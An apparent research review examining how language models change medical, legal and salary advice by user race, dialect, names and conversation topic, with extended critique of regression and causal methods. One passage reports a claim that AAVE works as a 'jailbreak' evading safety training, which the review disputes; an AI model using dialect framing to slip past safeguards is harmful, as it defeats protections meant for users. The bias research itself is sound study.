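Dialect and a stated race can have opposite effects. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Standard American English (SAE) and asked what the writer was like. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" when the prompt named the group, but associated writers of AAVE with words such as "lazy". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence,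 the models convicted 68.7% of AAVE writers and 62.1% of SAE writers. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard English could not explain the stereotypes.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still penalize dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated AAVE texts as less professional in tone than SAE texts, and rated the AAVE writers as less educated. These are judgments about a writer, whereas Tonneau and colleagues studied advice to a user. A model might rate AAVE writers as less educated and still give AAVE and SAE users the same medical advice.

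*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) directly compared dialect with stated identity. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B were asked to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, mostly taken from Wikipedia. In the explicit prompts, the user claimed to be a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The implicit prompts didn't describe the user, but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or Standard American English. The two models produced 26,628 responses in total.

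Qwen completed every sentence. Gemma failed to complete a sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when he claimed to be White. Only one word differed between those two prompts, so this is good evidence that the stated race affected the response. The difference between AAVE and SAE was only about 0.6 points. Stated race and dialect changed the tone of the completions in opposite directions, but the effects were tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, completions were 0.005 less negative for a stated Black identity than for a stated White one, and 0.006 more negative for AAVE than for SAE.

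Haq and Saldías attribute the failures to safety training that reacts to explicit identity words, and they describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that avoids it. Their count of the failures gives this little support. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals on policy grounds, and the White identity version had more of these than any other. The rest were evasive replies, such as requests for the full prompt, which Gemma may have produced simply because a sentence was unfinished. The dialect result also may not hold for other AAVE phrasings, because every AAVE prompt used the same instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

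In other tasks, explicit and implicit cues affect the answers in the same direction. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 requests for university and neighborhood recommendations to seven models. They measured the average share of people of the user's own race at the recommended places. For Black users who asked about universities, three of the models gave these results:

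| Cue | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Dialect | 9.5% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Associated activities or organizations | 14.0% | 9.2% | 13.1% |
| Explicit statement | 27.6% | 25.8% | 29.5% |

Dialect had almost no effect here, although in the study by Tonneau and colleagues it changed the answers more than most cues did. The explicit statement, "Keep in mind that I am Black", had by far the largest effect, but it is practically a request to use the information. A student who writes this may well want to hear about historically Black colleges. The smaller increase for students who only mentioned an activity or an organization is harder to defend, since they had not asked for race to play a part. When Kantharuban and colleagues then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations, the answer was yes in at most 7.7% of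 the cases with implicit cues.

For White users, stating their race made little difference. The universities GPT-4o recommended had an average White share of 77.6% without a cue and 79.7% with an explicit statement. A Black student who leaves race out, by contrast, gets a very different list from one who states it.

The figures for activities and organizations probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary hint, because the researchers asked each model for the ones most "uniquely and stereotypically associated" with each group, then tested the models with those suggestions. Real users mention many hobbies that no model would put on such a list.

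## Does the larger coefficient show that the guess causes the answer?

Tonneau and colleagues based their conclusion that the guess predicts answers better than the cue on regression coefficients, which give the average difference in the answer associated with one factor when the others stay the same. For LLaMA-3.1 8B's salary advice, the coefficient was $427 for a guess that the user was Black and $164 for a Black cue. The $427 may not be the effect of guessing that the user is Black, because the researchers assigned only the cue. The model made the guess, so the prompts for which it guessed a Black user may differ from the others in ways that also affect the salary. One large difference is the kind of cue they contain.

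### Which prompts produce the coefficient

Tonneau and colleagues do not report how the guesses of "Black" divide among the cues, but their prompt counts and guess rates allow an approximate calculation. Each of the three name lists and two conversation collections produced 1,000,000 salary prompts, half of them Black-cued. Of the 23 explicit statements, 11 describe the user as Black. Each of these comes before 5,000 requests, which makes 55,000 prompts. Dialect adds 5,000. Multiplying these counts by the share that LLaMA read as Black gives the last column:

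| Cue | Black-cued prompts | Share read as Black | Prompts read as Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, list with Jadarius and Laquanda | 500,000 | 11.2% | 56,000 |
| Names, other two lists | 1,000,000 | 4.7% | 47,000 |
| Earlier conversations, PRISM | 500,000 | 1.7% | 8,500 |
| Earlier conversations, other collection | 500,000 | 0.13% | 650 |
| Explicit statements | 55,000 | 99.4% | 54,700 |
| AAVE | 5,000 | 14.5% | 700 |
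| Total | 2,560,000 | 6.5% | 167,500 |

The shares are averages over the health, legal and salary requests, so the totals are approximate. LLaMA also classified some White-cued prompts as Black. Its error rates for each cue imply about 28,500 such prompts, which brings the total classified as Black to 196,000. Explicit statements account for 28% of that total, although they make up only about 2% of the salary prompts.

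The coefficient for the cued group compares Black-cued and White-cued prompts that led to the same guess. For more than 93% of the Black-cued prompts, LLaMA did not guess that the user was Black, so the $164 mostly describes names and conversations whose racial signal the model did not detect.

The $427 coefficient for the guess may partly reflect the kind of cue, because the published regressions have no term for it. The coefficient compares prompts with the same cued group but different guesses. Among the Black-cued prompts that LLaMA guessed were from Black users, about a third are explicit statements such as "User is Black", rather than names or old conversations. Among the 2.4 million Black-cued prompts that it did not, only about 300 are explicit statements.

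The mixing is worse for the other two models. By the same calculation, explicit statements make up about three quarters of the Black-cued salary prompts for which GPT-5.2 guessed Black, and more than 95% of those for which OLMo2-7B guessed Black. For OLMo2, "guessed Black" is therefore nearly equivalent to "contains an explicit statement that the model recognized".

Suppose, for illustration, that an explicit statement raises LLaMA's recommended salary by $1,000 whichever race it names, and that the guess has no effect. With the prompt counts above, and leaving readability aside, the regression would still give the guess a coefficient of about $270. An increase of about $1,600 would produce the whole $427. Nobody has shown that explicit statements have such an effect, but adding a cue can evidently change LLaMA's answers for reasons other than race. White-cued prompts led to recommended salaries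 about $700 higher than prompts with no race cue, with the guess and readability held constant.

Tonneau and colleagues reran the regressions with added controls for prompt length, variety of vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness. These features distinguish earlier conversations from the other cues very well, but they hardly distinguish names from explicit statements. Prompts with either of those two cues average 48 or 49 words and score nearly the same on the other features. The extra controls therefore can't replace a term for the kind of cue.

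The analysis of the AAVE prompts alone includes only one kind of cue, so it avoids the mixing. In that analysis, LLaMA's salary coefficient for a guess of "Black" was −$11,057, while GPT-5.2's was +$6,214. These figures are no better as estimates of a causal effect, because the analysis compared requests about different jobs, some much better paid than others. But LLaMA's coefficient changed from +$427 to −$11,057, so it clearly depends a great deal on which prompts the regression compares.

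The study's best evidence that registering a user's race can change the answer comes from the explicit statements. "User is Black" and "User is White" have the same format, and the researchers report that average answers to such pairs often differed. But these differences can't show that the guess matters more than the cue, because LLaMA's guess agreed with the statement nearly every time.

### Controlling for something the cue has changed

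Adding a term for the kind of cue would not remove every problem, because the model's guess is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the experimental treatment may have affected it. Here the treatment is the cue, which is intended to affect the guess. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that controlling for such a variable can undo the benefit of random assignment.

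The researchers showed 1,182 people a short biography of Allison Eid, then a judge on Colorado's supreme court, and asked how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the U.S. Supreme Court. This line lowered support by 0.214 on a four-point scale. Participants then rated how conservative they thought Eid was. When the researchers controlled for the distance between that rating and the participant's own position, the effect of the line shrank to 0.057 and was no longer significant. Among people who placed themselves close to Eid, the line seemed to raise support by 0.257.

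The line made Eid look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it tended to be more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it. Comparing these two groups meant comparing people with different politics, even though the original assignment was random.

The same thing can happen when a regression holds the model's guess constant. The names that LLaMA read as White include nearly every White-cued name, but underrepresent the Black-cued names that it readily recognizes as Black. The typical Black-cued name in this group is therefore more like Marcus or Naomi than Jadarius, and such names may also suggest a different age or social class. The $164 coefficient thus compares White names with a selected group of Black names, and the selection could raise or lower it.

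Name-based audits of people have had this problem too. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received an email about voter ID laws from a sender with a Latino or a non-Latino White name. Officials replied to 64.8% of the Latino senders and 70.5% of the White ones. The original researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But an official who replies to a Latino sender may be more helpful in general than one who replies only to White senders. The replies could then look equally friendly even if every official was less friendly to Latinos.

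In experiments on people, researchers might try to avoid post-treatment bias by measuring a variable before the treatment, but asking about it first can change how people respond. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off. With a language model, researchers can ask for the guess in a separate run, so the question doesn't affect the model's other response. The guess is still post-treatment, because the model makes it after reading the cue.

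### A guess that predicts the answer without causing it

Suppose that a model reacts to casual wording in two unrelated ways. It sometimes guesses that the writer is Black, and it says "yes" less often. The numbers here are invented:

| Wording | Black-cued prompts | White-cued prompts | Guesses "Black" | Answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 300 | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| Plain | 700 | 900 | 0% | 80% |

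The guess has no effect on the answer in this example. A casual prompt has a 60% chance of a "yes" whether the model guesses Black or White.

An analyst who had not measured the wording would have to leave it out. All 200 prompts with a guess of "Black" are casual, so 60% of them get a "yes". The 1,800 prompts with a guess of "White" are mostly plain, and 78% of them get a "yes". That is a difference of 18 points, while the cued groups differ by only four, 74% against 78%. A regression with both the guess and the cued group would give the guess a coefficient of about −17 points and the cued group about −2. The guess predicts the answer far better than the cue does, but only because it is a better sign of casual wording.

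Including the wording in the regression would solve this, since the guess makes no difference among casual prompts. The real study uses the readability grade to control for wording, but the grade depends only on the length of words and sentences and misses most of what makes a text casual. Even so, adding it changed some results a lot. For OLMo2's legal answers, the coefficient for a guess of "Black" went from −1.7 percentage points to +4.8. Another measure of wording might change it again.

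### The parallel with patients who do not take the drug

Medical trials often have a similar gap between the treatment patients are assigned and the treatment they take. Researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, but some patients never take the drug, and some in the placebo group get it elsewhere. Comparing everyone who took the drug with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because people who take their pills may also look after themselves better. In demographic probing, the cue corresponds to the assignment and the guess to taking the drug. By the calculation above, LLaMA's guess followed the Black cue in only 6.5% of the salary prompts.

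Montgomery and colleagues describe two accepted ways to analyze such a trial. The first compares the groups as assigned, regardless of who took the drug, and gives the intention-to-treat effect. Here, that effect is the average answer to Black-cued prompts minus the average answer to White-cued ones. It is a sound estimate of the cue's effect, including any effect of its wording, but it will be small if the model seldom registers the cue.

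To estimate the effect of the drug itself, researchers use the random assignment as what statisticians call an instrument. In the simplest case, they divide the effect of the assignment on the outcome by its effect on who takes the drug. The equivalent for a model would be

$$\text{effect of the guess} = \frac{\text{average answer with Black cue} - \text{average answer with White cue}}{\text{share read as Black with Black cue} - \text{share read as Black with White cue}}$$

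On the name list where LLaMA did best, it guessed "Black" for 11.2% of the prompts with Black names and roughly 1.7% of those with White names, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. If the Black names raised the average recommendation by, say, $50, the formula would give an effect of about $530 for the guess. The names changed the guess in about one prompt in ten, so the effect in those prompts would have to be about ten times the average. The result would hold only for prompts in which the name changes the guess, and it would require that a Black name never makes the model less likely to guess "Black" than a White name would.

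The formula works only if the cue affects the answer solely through the guess. Suppose $20 of the $50 arose because the model associates the Black names with an older generation. The division would enlarge that $20 too, so about $210 of the $530 would have nothing to do with the guess.

This error grows as the cue gets weaker. An earlier conversation from PRISM raised the rate of "Black" guesses by only about 1.25 points, so dividing by that increase would multiply any direct effect of the conversation by 80. In the casual-wording example, the Black cue lowers the rate of "yes" answers by four points and raises the rate of "Black" guesses by ten. The formula then puts the effect of the guess at −40 points, when the true effect is zero, which is a larger error than the regression made.

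### Rewriting the text and keeping its meaning

Another approach is to change the background that a request implies and keep the rest of the request the same. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) starts from a structural causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which variables determine which others. In this diagram, the text determines both its meaning and the background that the model infers for the user, and these two determine the response. The paper's example is the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, for whom a football is brown. If the user wrote "colour", black and white would be a better answer.

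Implicit personalization takes place, by their definition, if there are two backgrounds *b*₀ and *b*₁ for which

$$P(\text{response} \mid do(B = b_0)) \neq P(\text{response} \mid do(B = b_1))$$

*B* is the inferred background, and *do* means that someone sets it from outside rather than observing it. In the casual-wording example, prompts where the model guesses "Black" get fewer "yes" answers, but forcing the model to guess "Black" would not change the answers.

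Jin and colleagues considered it beyond the methods of the time to find *B* inside a model and set it, so they proposed an "indirect intervention":

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as speakers of SAE and AAVE.
2. Take a text typical of one background.
3. Rewrite it in the style of the other background without changing its meaning.
4. Give both versions to the model and compare the responses.
5. Repeat this for many texts and test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

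For numerical outcomes, the test randomly flips the signs of the pairs' differences, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. If the recalculated averages are rarely as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In one case study, Jin and colleagues collected 518 essay questions from the GRE and TOEFL. GPT-4 rewrote each question in AAVE and in the English of a second-language learner. Seven models wrote essays for all three versions, and an automated scorer graded them. Jin and colleagues concluded that only Alpaca, an early open model, wrote essays of different quality for the different styles. Its average scores for SAE and AAVE differed by 0.79 points, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4.

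The paper's own figures suggest a broader effect. Under its planned criterion, a model counts as personalizing if any of the three comparisons between styles has a p-value below 0.017. Six of the seven models meet that criterion, including GPT-4, whose p-value for SAE against AAVE is below 0.005. The differences do not follow a common pattern, since GPT-4's and Llama 2 13B's have opposite signs.

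These differences can be attributed to an inferred background only if rewriting the questions changed nothing else. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the original question includes the instruction to "use specific reasons to support your answer", while the AAVE version has only "Why you say that?" A model could easily write a less specific essay in reply, whoever it thought was asking. The AAVE questions were also longer, averaging 113 words against 96. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite may not preserve the meaning, but they expect this to be a minor problem because models rewrite text well.

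Tonneau and colleagues prepared their AAVE prompts more carefully. They assembled the prompts from 546 components, and a native speaker who checked them all had to correct only two. The typical length did not change. But even a perfect translation has a different style, and style can affect a response directly. A model may answer a casual question with a casual essay simply because such texts usually continue that way.

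Jin and colleagues also argue that the method underestimates the effect, because a model may infer a different background from the one the text was meant to suggest. That is true if the inferred background is the only thing that differs between the two versions, just as a drug looks weaker in a trial when some patients skip their pills. If the rewriting also changes the answer in other ways, the estimate can be too large instead. The method directly measures the intention-to-treat effect of the rewriting, which can be read as an effect of the inferred background only if nothing else differs between the versions.

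### How audit studies deal with perceived race

Researchers who send out fictitious job applications usually can't ask employers what race they thought the applicant was, but they can ask other people what race the names suggest. When Gaddis did this with 7,881 respondents, they identified Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time when no last name was given. Adding a typically Black last name raised this to 82.5%, and adding a typically White one lowered it to 66.5%. A researcher can therefore make the signal stronger or weaker without changing the first name.

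This suggests a test. If perceived race causes the outcome, the gap between Black and White applicants should grow as more people recognize the race their names signal. One could run the same test on a model. GPT-5.2 read 35.6% of the Black-named prompts from one list as Black and 8.6% from another, so if its guess affects its salary advice, the first list should produce a gap about four times as large. But the difference would be hard to detect. In the regression on all the cues, GPT-5.2's salary coefficient for a guess of "Black" was $1,239. Even if all of that were causal, the expected gaps would be at most about $440 and $110, which differ by less than 0.5% of a $90,000 salary.

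Recognition is also tied to social class. Gaddis's respondents recognized 91.8% of the Black names whose bearers had the least educated mothers, but only 59.5% of those whose bearers had the most educated. Choosing the most recognizable Black names therefore strengthens the signal of lower social class as well as the signal of race. Some pairs of names in his birth records help to separate the two signals. About 92% of the children named DaQuan had a Black mother, as did about 92% of those named Jabari, but 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'. If a model gives different advice to users with these two names, the names' racial makeup can't be the reason, although the model may still recognize one name as Black more easily than the other.

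*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) presents a database that makes such comparisons easier. It has ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings of 26 other social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. Tonneau and colleagues took one of their name lists from the database. They could have used the other ratings to match Black and White names on the traits most likely to affect salary advice.

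An experimenter can't assign a person's race, which makes it hard to say what "the effect of race" would mean. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effect of the race that a decision maker perceives, since an experimenter can often change that. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment then begins when the decision maker first perceives the trait. Researchers can safely control for anything already settled by then, but anything later may be a consequence of the perception.

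On this view, the model's guess is the treatment itself, and Tonneau and colleagues were right to measure it. But the guess is still not random, even if we call it the treatment. The timing is also clear for only some cues. A memory line comes before the request, so the model can register the user's race before it reads about the symptom. With AAVE, the same words describe the symptom and give evidence about the user, so no point in the text separates what came before the guess from what came after.

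*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024) makes the more basic objection that perceiving a person's race and perceiving other features relevant to a decision are often parts of the same act, so trying to separate their effects is a mistake. This is plausible for dialect, where noticing the grammar is a large part of perceiving the speaker as Black. It is less persuasive for "User is Black" and "User is White", where the researcher can change one word and nothing else.

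### What a better regression would include

Tonneau and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers could improve the analysis without collecting new answers. The simplest change is to estimate the effect of the guess separately for each kind of cue. This would compare names only with other names, and the explicit statements could no longer affect the estimates for the other kinds of cue.

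Fixed effects for each name and each earlier conversation would control for more. The same 600 name entries and 400 conversations recur with thousands of requests, so each can have its own baseline. This would remove whatever else "Tyrone" conveys on average, such as age or class. The regression would then rely on cases where the model guesses "Black" for Tyrone with one request but not with another. It could no longer estimate a coefficient for the cued group, since a name's cued group never changes, but that coefficient is of little use here. The cue's total effect is easier to interpret, and researchers should estimate it without controlling for the guess.

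The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each coefficient, also need to account for this repetition. A million prompts from one list contain only 200 names, so each name appears 5,000 times, and an oddity of one name can look like a reliable pattern. The paper marks GPT-5.2's $1,239 coefficient as highly significant in the main analysis but doesn't mark it as significant in the analysis with extra controls, where the coefficient is the same. This gives some reason for concern, because the standard errors were probably calculated differently in the two analyses.

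For the open models, the probability of the word "Black" would be more informative than the forced choice, which records only the model's best guess. Montgomery and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis for studies of this kind. It could then estimate how strongly an unmeasured feature of the wording would have to affect both the guess and the answer to account for the coefficient.

No regression can completely rule out such a feature, because the model bases its guess on the text. To rule it out, a researcher has to change the guess without changing the text. This is hardly possible with an employer, but it may be possible with an open model, because researchers can alter its internal activity directly.

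## Could topic and wording explain the differences instead?

Kearney and colleagues placed each of the 8,011 conversations in PRISM before each of 534 questions, then tested whether the answers differed by the group each user had reported belonging to. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. Each question had the same wording for every user, so only the earlier conversation could make the answers differ.

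They tested Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. They recorded the probability of "yes" for each yes-or-no question and a dollar figure for each salary question. They then compared groups using regressions that usually held the user's other characteristics and the type of conversation constant.

Llama 3 answered a little under half of the medical questions differently for Black and White users, at a threshold where chance alone would produce a difference on about one in twenty. In some areas the share was more than half. These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the versions of the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain.

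Some differences went in a consistent direction across a whole set of questions. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White ones, though the largest gap was just over $400. They were more likely to advise users from most non-White groups to seek medical attention, and less likely to advise older users to do so. On political questions, they gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users and more conservative answers to Black and older users.

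Kearney and colleagues attribute the medical differences to "automatic and hidden implicit inferences of user identity", but they did not measure what either model inferred. Their regressions control for whether PRISM participants were asked to discuss values, a controversial topic or anything they liked, but not for what they discussed. If Black and White participants talked about different things, the models could have responded to the subject matter rather than to an inferred identity.

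### How large the group differences are

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested that possibility in their 2026 study. They used the PRISM conversations and 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants live in India and the United States. After each conversation, they asked 50 questions from each of Kearney and colleagues' five areas and averaged the answers for each area. The three main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B.

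There were 80 combinations of dataset, subject area and characteristic, such as age or religion. The groups' average answers differed significantly in 55 of these for Qwen, 45 for Llama and 36 for Gemma, but the differences were small. The significant salary gaps between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and were at most $883. For the yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points on legal questions to 2.2 on benefits. The largest gap was 4.9 points, equivalent to about two or three changed answers in 50.

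It is fairer to compare these averages with the typical difference between two users, which was roughly $1,500 to $1,700 for Gemma's salary advice on PRISM. The largest differences between individual conversations, $20,000 for salaries and 50 points for the other questions, make the averages look tiny because they come from the most extreme pairs.

The small average differences are also consistent with Kearney and colleagues' finding that answers to many questions varied with the user's group. If a model says "yes" more often to Black users on ten questions and less often on ten others, the differences can cancel out in the average, but they still affect someone who asks only one of those questions. The averages are good evidence against a large, consistent advantage for any group, but weaker evidence against group differences on particular questions.

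### Which features predict the advice

The researchers then used regression to predict each conversation's average answer from several kinds of features:

- the self-reported groups of the user
- the conversation's topic
- emotion, sentiment and politeness
- readability, length and variety of vocabulary
- how concrete the words are
- categories of words, such as first-person pronouns, from a standard dictionary for text analysis

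They measured the features of the text separately for the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. For topics in PRISM, they used 22 clusters of similar opening messages, plus a category for the 30% of conversations that fitted none. In the Community Alignment Dataset, they counted each of the 560 opening prompts written by the organizers as a topic.

Many of these features overlap. Long sentences, for example, also make a text harder to read. The researchers therefore used an elastic net, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients *β* that minimize

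$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2+\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

Here *y* is the actual average answer after a conversation and *ŷ* is the predicted one. The first penalty can reduce an unhelpful feature's coefficient to zero, and the second tends to spread weight among overlapping features. The researchers chose the penalty strengths, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, by testing predictions on conversations left out of the fitting.

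Topic was generally the strongest predictor. The table shows the largest coefficient of each kind for Llama's salary advice, in dollars, ignoring the sign.

| Kind of feature | Community Alignment | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 4,218 | 1,445 |
| Word categories | 728 | 350 |
| Sentiment | 311 | 50 |
| Emotion | 108 | 137 |
| User's group | 84 | 116 |
| Readability | 22 | 52 |

With all the features together, the Community Alignment regression accounted for 77.5% of the variance in Llama's salary advice, so the advice can largely be predicted from the conversation.

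The topic coefficients seem to be on a different scale from the others, which makes the table a poor guide to exactly how much more topic matters. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe the coefficients as standardized, so each should give the effect of a change of one standard deviation. But no Community Alignment topic covers more than 233 conversations, so a topic's standard deviation is less than a tenth of the difference between having the topic and not having it. If the $4,218 coefficient were standardized, having the topic would change the salary by more than $40,000, twice the largest difference between any two conversations.

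The advantage of topic was also less consistent on PRISM, where the topics are much broader. For Qwen's salary and political advice, other features had larger coefficients than topic. When the researchers repeated the analysis with ordinary linear regression, the largest coefficient for a group exceeded the largest for a topic in four of the 15 PRISM regressions, although the average coefficient was larger for topics in all 15.

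Some of the topic effects are hard to justify. Models were more likely to tell users to see a doctor if the users had discussed pets or adventurous holidays, and less likely if they had asked for creative writing. Conversations about job searches raised the chance that a model would tell the user they qualified for government benefits. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma gave more favorable legal advice and Qwen gave less favorable advice.

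A topic effect could still involve an inference about the user. If a model recommends a higher salary after a conversation about luxury travel, the topic's association with large sums may have raised the figure directly, or the model may have inferred that the user is well off. Neplenbroek and colleagues show that topic predicts advice much better than the user's actual demographics do, but their regression didn't include the group the model guessed, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

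### Same topic or same group?

The researchers also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. They calculated how much the advice differed between two users depending on whether they shared a topic and whether they shared a group, then averaged the results over all the demographic characteristics. These are the average differences in Gemma's recommended salaries:

| | Same group | Different group |
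|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic increased the difference by $194 within a group and by $173 between groups. Changing the group increased it by $25 for users who shared a topic and by $4 for users who did not. In every subject area, Llama and Qwen also gave more similar advice to users who shared a topic.

Even so, two users with the same topic and the same group typically got salaries almost $1,500 apart, so most of the variation came from something other than the broad topic or the group. For instance, two people can both talk about travel while one plans to stay in a hostel and the other in a palace. The 560 opening prompts in the Community Alignment Dataset capture such details much better than PRISM's 22 clusters, which may be one reason topic predicted so much more of the advice there.

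The averages over all characteristics may also hide a larger effect of one of them. The $25 average includes both characteristics for which groups hardly differed, such as marital status, and those for which they differed most, such as region of birth.

### How a topic can carry a group difference

A model can give two groups different advice without guessing anyone's group if the groups tend to discuss different topics. Younger participants in PRISM talked about job searches more often than older ones, and conversations about job searches were associated with lower recommended salaries. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that this helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to younger users.

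Suppose 10% of younger users and 2% of older users have discussed a job search, and that discussing one lowers the salary the model recommends by $1,000. The average recommended salary will then be $80 lower for younger users than for older users, even if the model has no information about age. An older user who discusses a job search also gets a recommendation that is $1,000 lower. In this example, topic is a mediator, a variable through which the group difference affects the answer.

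The pattern may be specific to the models tested. Kearney and colleagues used the same PRISM conversations and found lower salaries for older users, not younger ones. They tested different models and held gender and ethnicity constant in their regression. Job searches may affect those models differently, or something else about older users' conversations may outweigh that effect.

To measure how much of the group differences topic could explain, Neplenbroek and colleagues ran their elastic net with and without topic. Adding it reduced the influence of the group features by 15.1%, an average of the median changes in 30 regressions. Topic, as measured here, therefore accounts for only a small part of the group differences. The remainder is not evidence that the models guessed the users' groups, since it could also come from details that the topic labels miss.

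Even the 15% reduction is hard to interpret. The individual results average a reduction of about 21% for the Community Alignment Dataset and 9% for PRISM. If the reduction occurred because groups choose different topics, it should be larger in PRISM, where participants wrote their own opening messages. In Community Alignment, most opening prompts were assigned at random, so different groups should have received similar topics.

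One possible reason for the overall reduction is that the more detailed Community Alignment topics corrected for chance differences in which prompts each group received. Another is that adding a strong predictor to the regression can make the elastic net shrink weak coefficients further. Neither would show that the groups' own choices of topic led to different advice. The job-search example is plausible, but the reduction is weak evidence of how often such cases occur.

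Random assignment makes the Community Alignment results stronger evidence that topic affects the advice. People who choose to discuss luxury travel may differ from others in many ways, but those assigned a prompt about it should be much like everyone else. Any consistent difference in the advice must then come from the prompt and the conversation that followed.

The researchers also told Llama and Qwen to reflect on biases from "inferred or stated user characteristics" and to give fair advice. The number of significant group differences fell from 16 to 9 on political questions but stayed at 18 on salaries, where the average gap between the most distinct groups went from $334 to $336. The salary result is consistent with differences caused by topics, because the instruction doesn't mention topics. But a model may also be unable to follow such an instruction, so the result doesn't rule out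 an effect of guessed identity.

### Can dialect change answers without a guess about race?

Dialect provides the clearest example of answers changing without a recorded guess about the user's group. OLMo2-7B never labeled an AAVE prompt "Black", yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested. When the same requests were written in AAVE instead of SAE, the model's rate of "yes" answers rose by about 8% on health questions and 4% on legal ones, and its recommended salaries fell by 8%.

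Readability doesn't explain these gaps. The AAVE wording lowers the reading grade level by about 0.65. Multiplied by OLMo2's coefficients from the main regression, that drop predicts slightly fewer "yes" answers on health and legal questions, but the model gave more. It also predicts a salary decrease of about $260, while the observed 8% gap amounts to $7,200 on a $90,000 salary. Some other aspect of the wording must matter, unless OLMo2 inferred something about the speaker that the forced-choice question failed to detect.

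City names could explain part of the differences. The translations replaced some of them with nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago. Salaries and laws depend on location, so a model that handles the nickname less well might change its answer for that reason alone. Rerunning the salary and legal prompts with the standard names would be an easy check. The health questions don't name a city, so nicknames can't explain the gap there.

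Other research suggests that models represent dialect clearly. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models the same reasoning problems in AAVE and SAE. A linear probe on the models' internal activity just before they answered identified the dialect at least 99% of the time. The models were about 3.1 percentage points less accurate on the AAVE versions. Translating the problems into another language or adding random typing errors lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the larger drop on AAVE is probably not just a reaction to unusual text.

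These results make it plausible that OLMo2 also distinguishes AAVE from SAE, although Yang did not test it. But a model can distinguish the dialects without representing the speaker's race. It might answer differently because the grammar is less familiar, because the request sounds informal, or because it associates the dialect with a kind of person.

The last possibility means that an effect of wording can still be racial bias. In the preprint of their dialect study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) examined eight features of AAVE separately, including "finna", "ain't" and the use of "be" for habitual actions. Each one alone led the models to associate the writer with negative stereotypes, and the association was stronger in texts with more of these features. The stereotypes most resembled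 those that Americans reported about African Americans in the 1930s. A model can therefore learn a prejudice about Black people as an association with AAVE features, and apply it without classifying the user as Black.

### The regression on AAVE prompts alone

Tonneau and colleagues tried to separate the guess from the wording by analyzing only the AAVE prompts. The cued group is the same in all of them, so the regression contains only the model's guess and the readability grade. In the table, an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The last column gives the effect of readability in the main regression, which includes every cue and compares versions of the same request.

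| Model and task | Guess of "Black", AAVE only | One extra grade, AAVE only | One extra grade, all cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, health | +6.1 points* | −10.0 points* | −1.2 points* |
| LLaMA-3.1, legal | 0.0 points | +4.3 points* | −2.3 points* |
| LLaMA-3.1, salary | −$11,057* | −$1,257* | +$110* |
| OLMo2, health | no estimate | −2.2 points* | +0.4 points* |
| OLMo2, legal | no estimate | −1.1 points* | +3.7 points* |
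| OLMo2, salary | no estimate | −$771 | +$400* |
| GPT-5.2, health | −2.4 points | −4.5 points* | +0.5 points* |
| GPT-5.2, legal | +3.0 points | +7.3 points* | −0.2 points* |
| GPT-5.2, salary | +$6,214* | −$1,954* | −$254* |

Among the AAVE prompts, readability was a significant predictor in eight of nine cases. The model's guess was significant in three of the six cases where the researchers could estimate its effect. They could not estimate it for OLMo2 because that model almost never guessed "Black".

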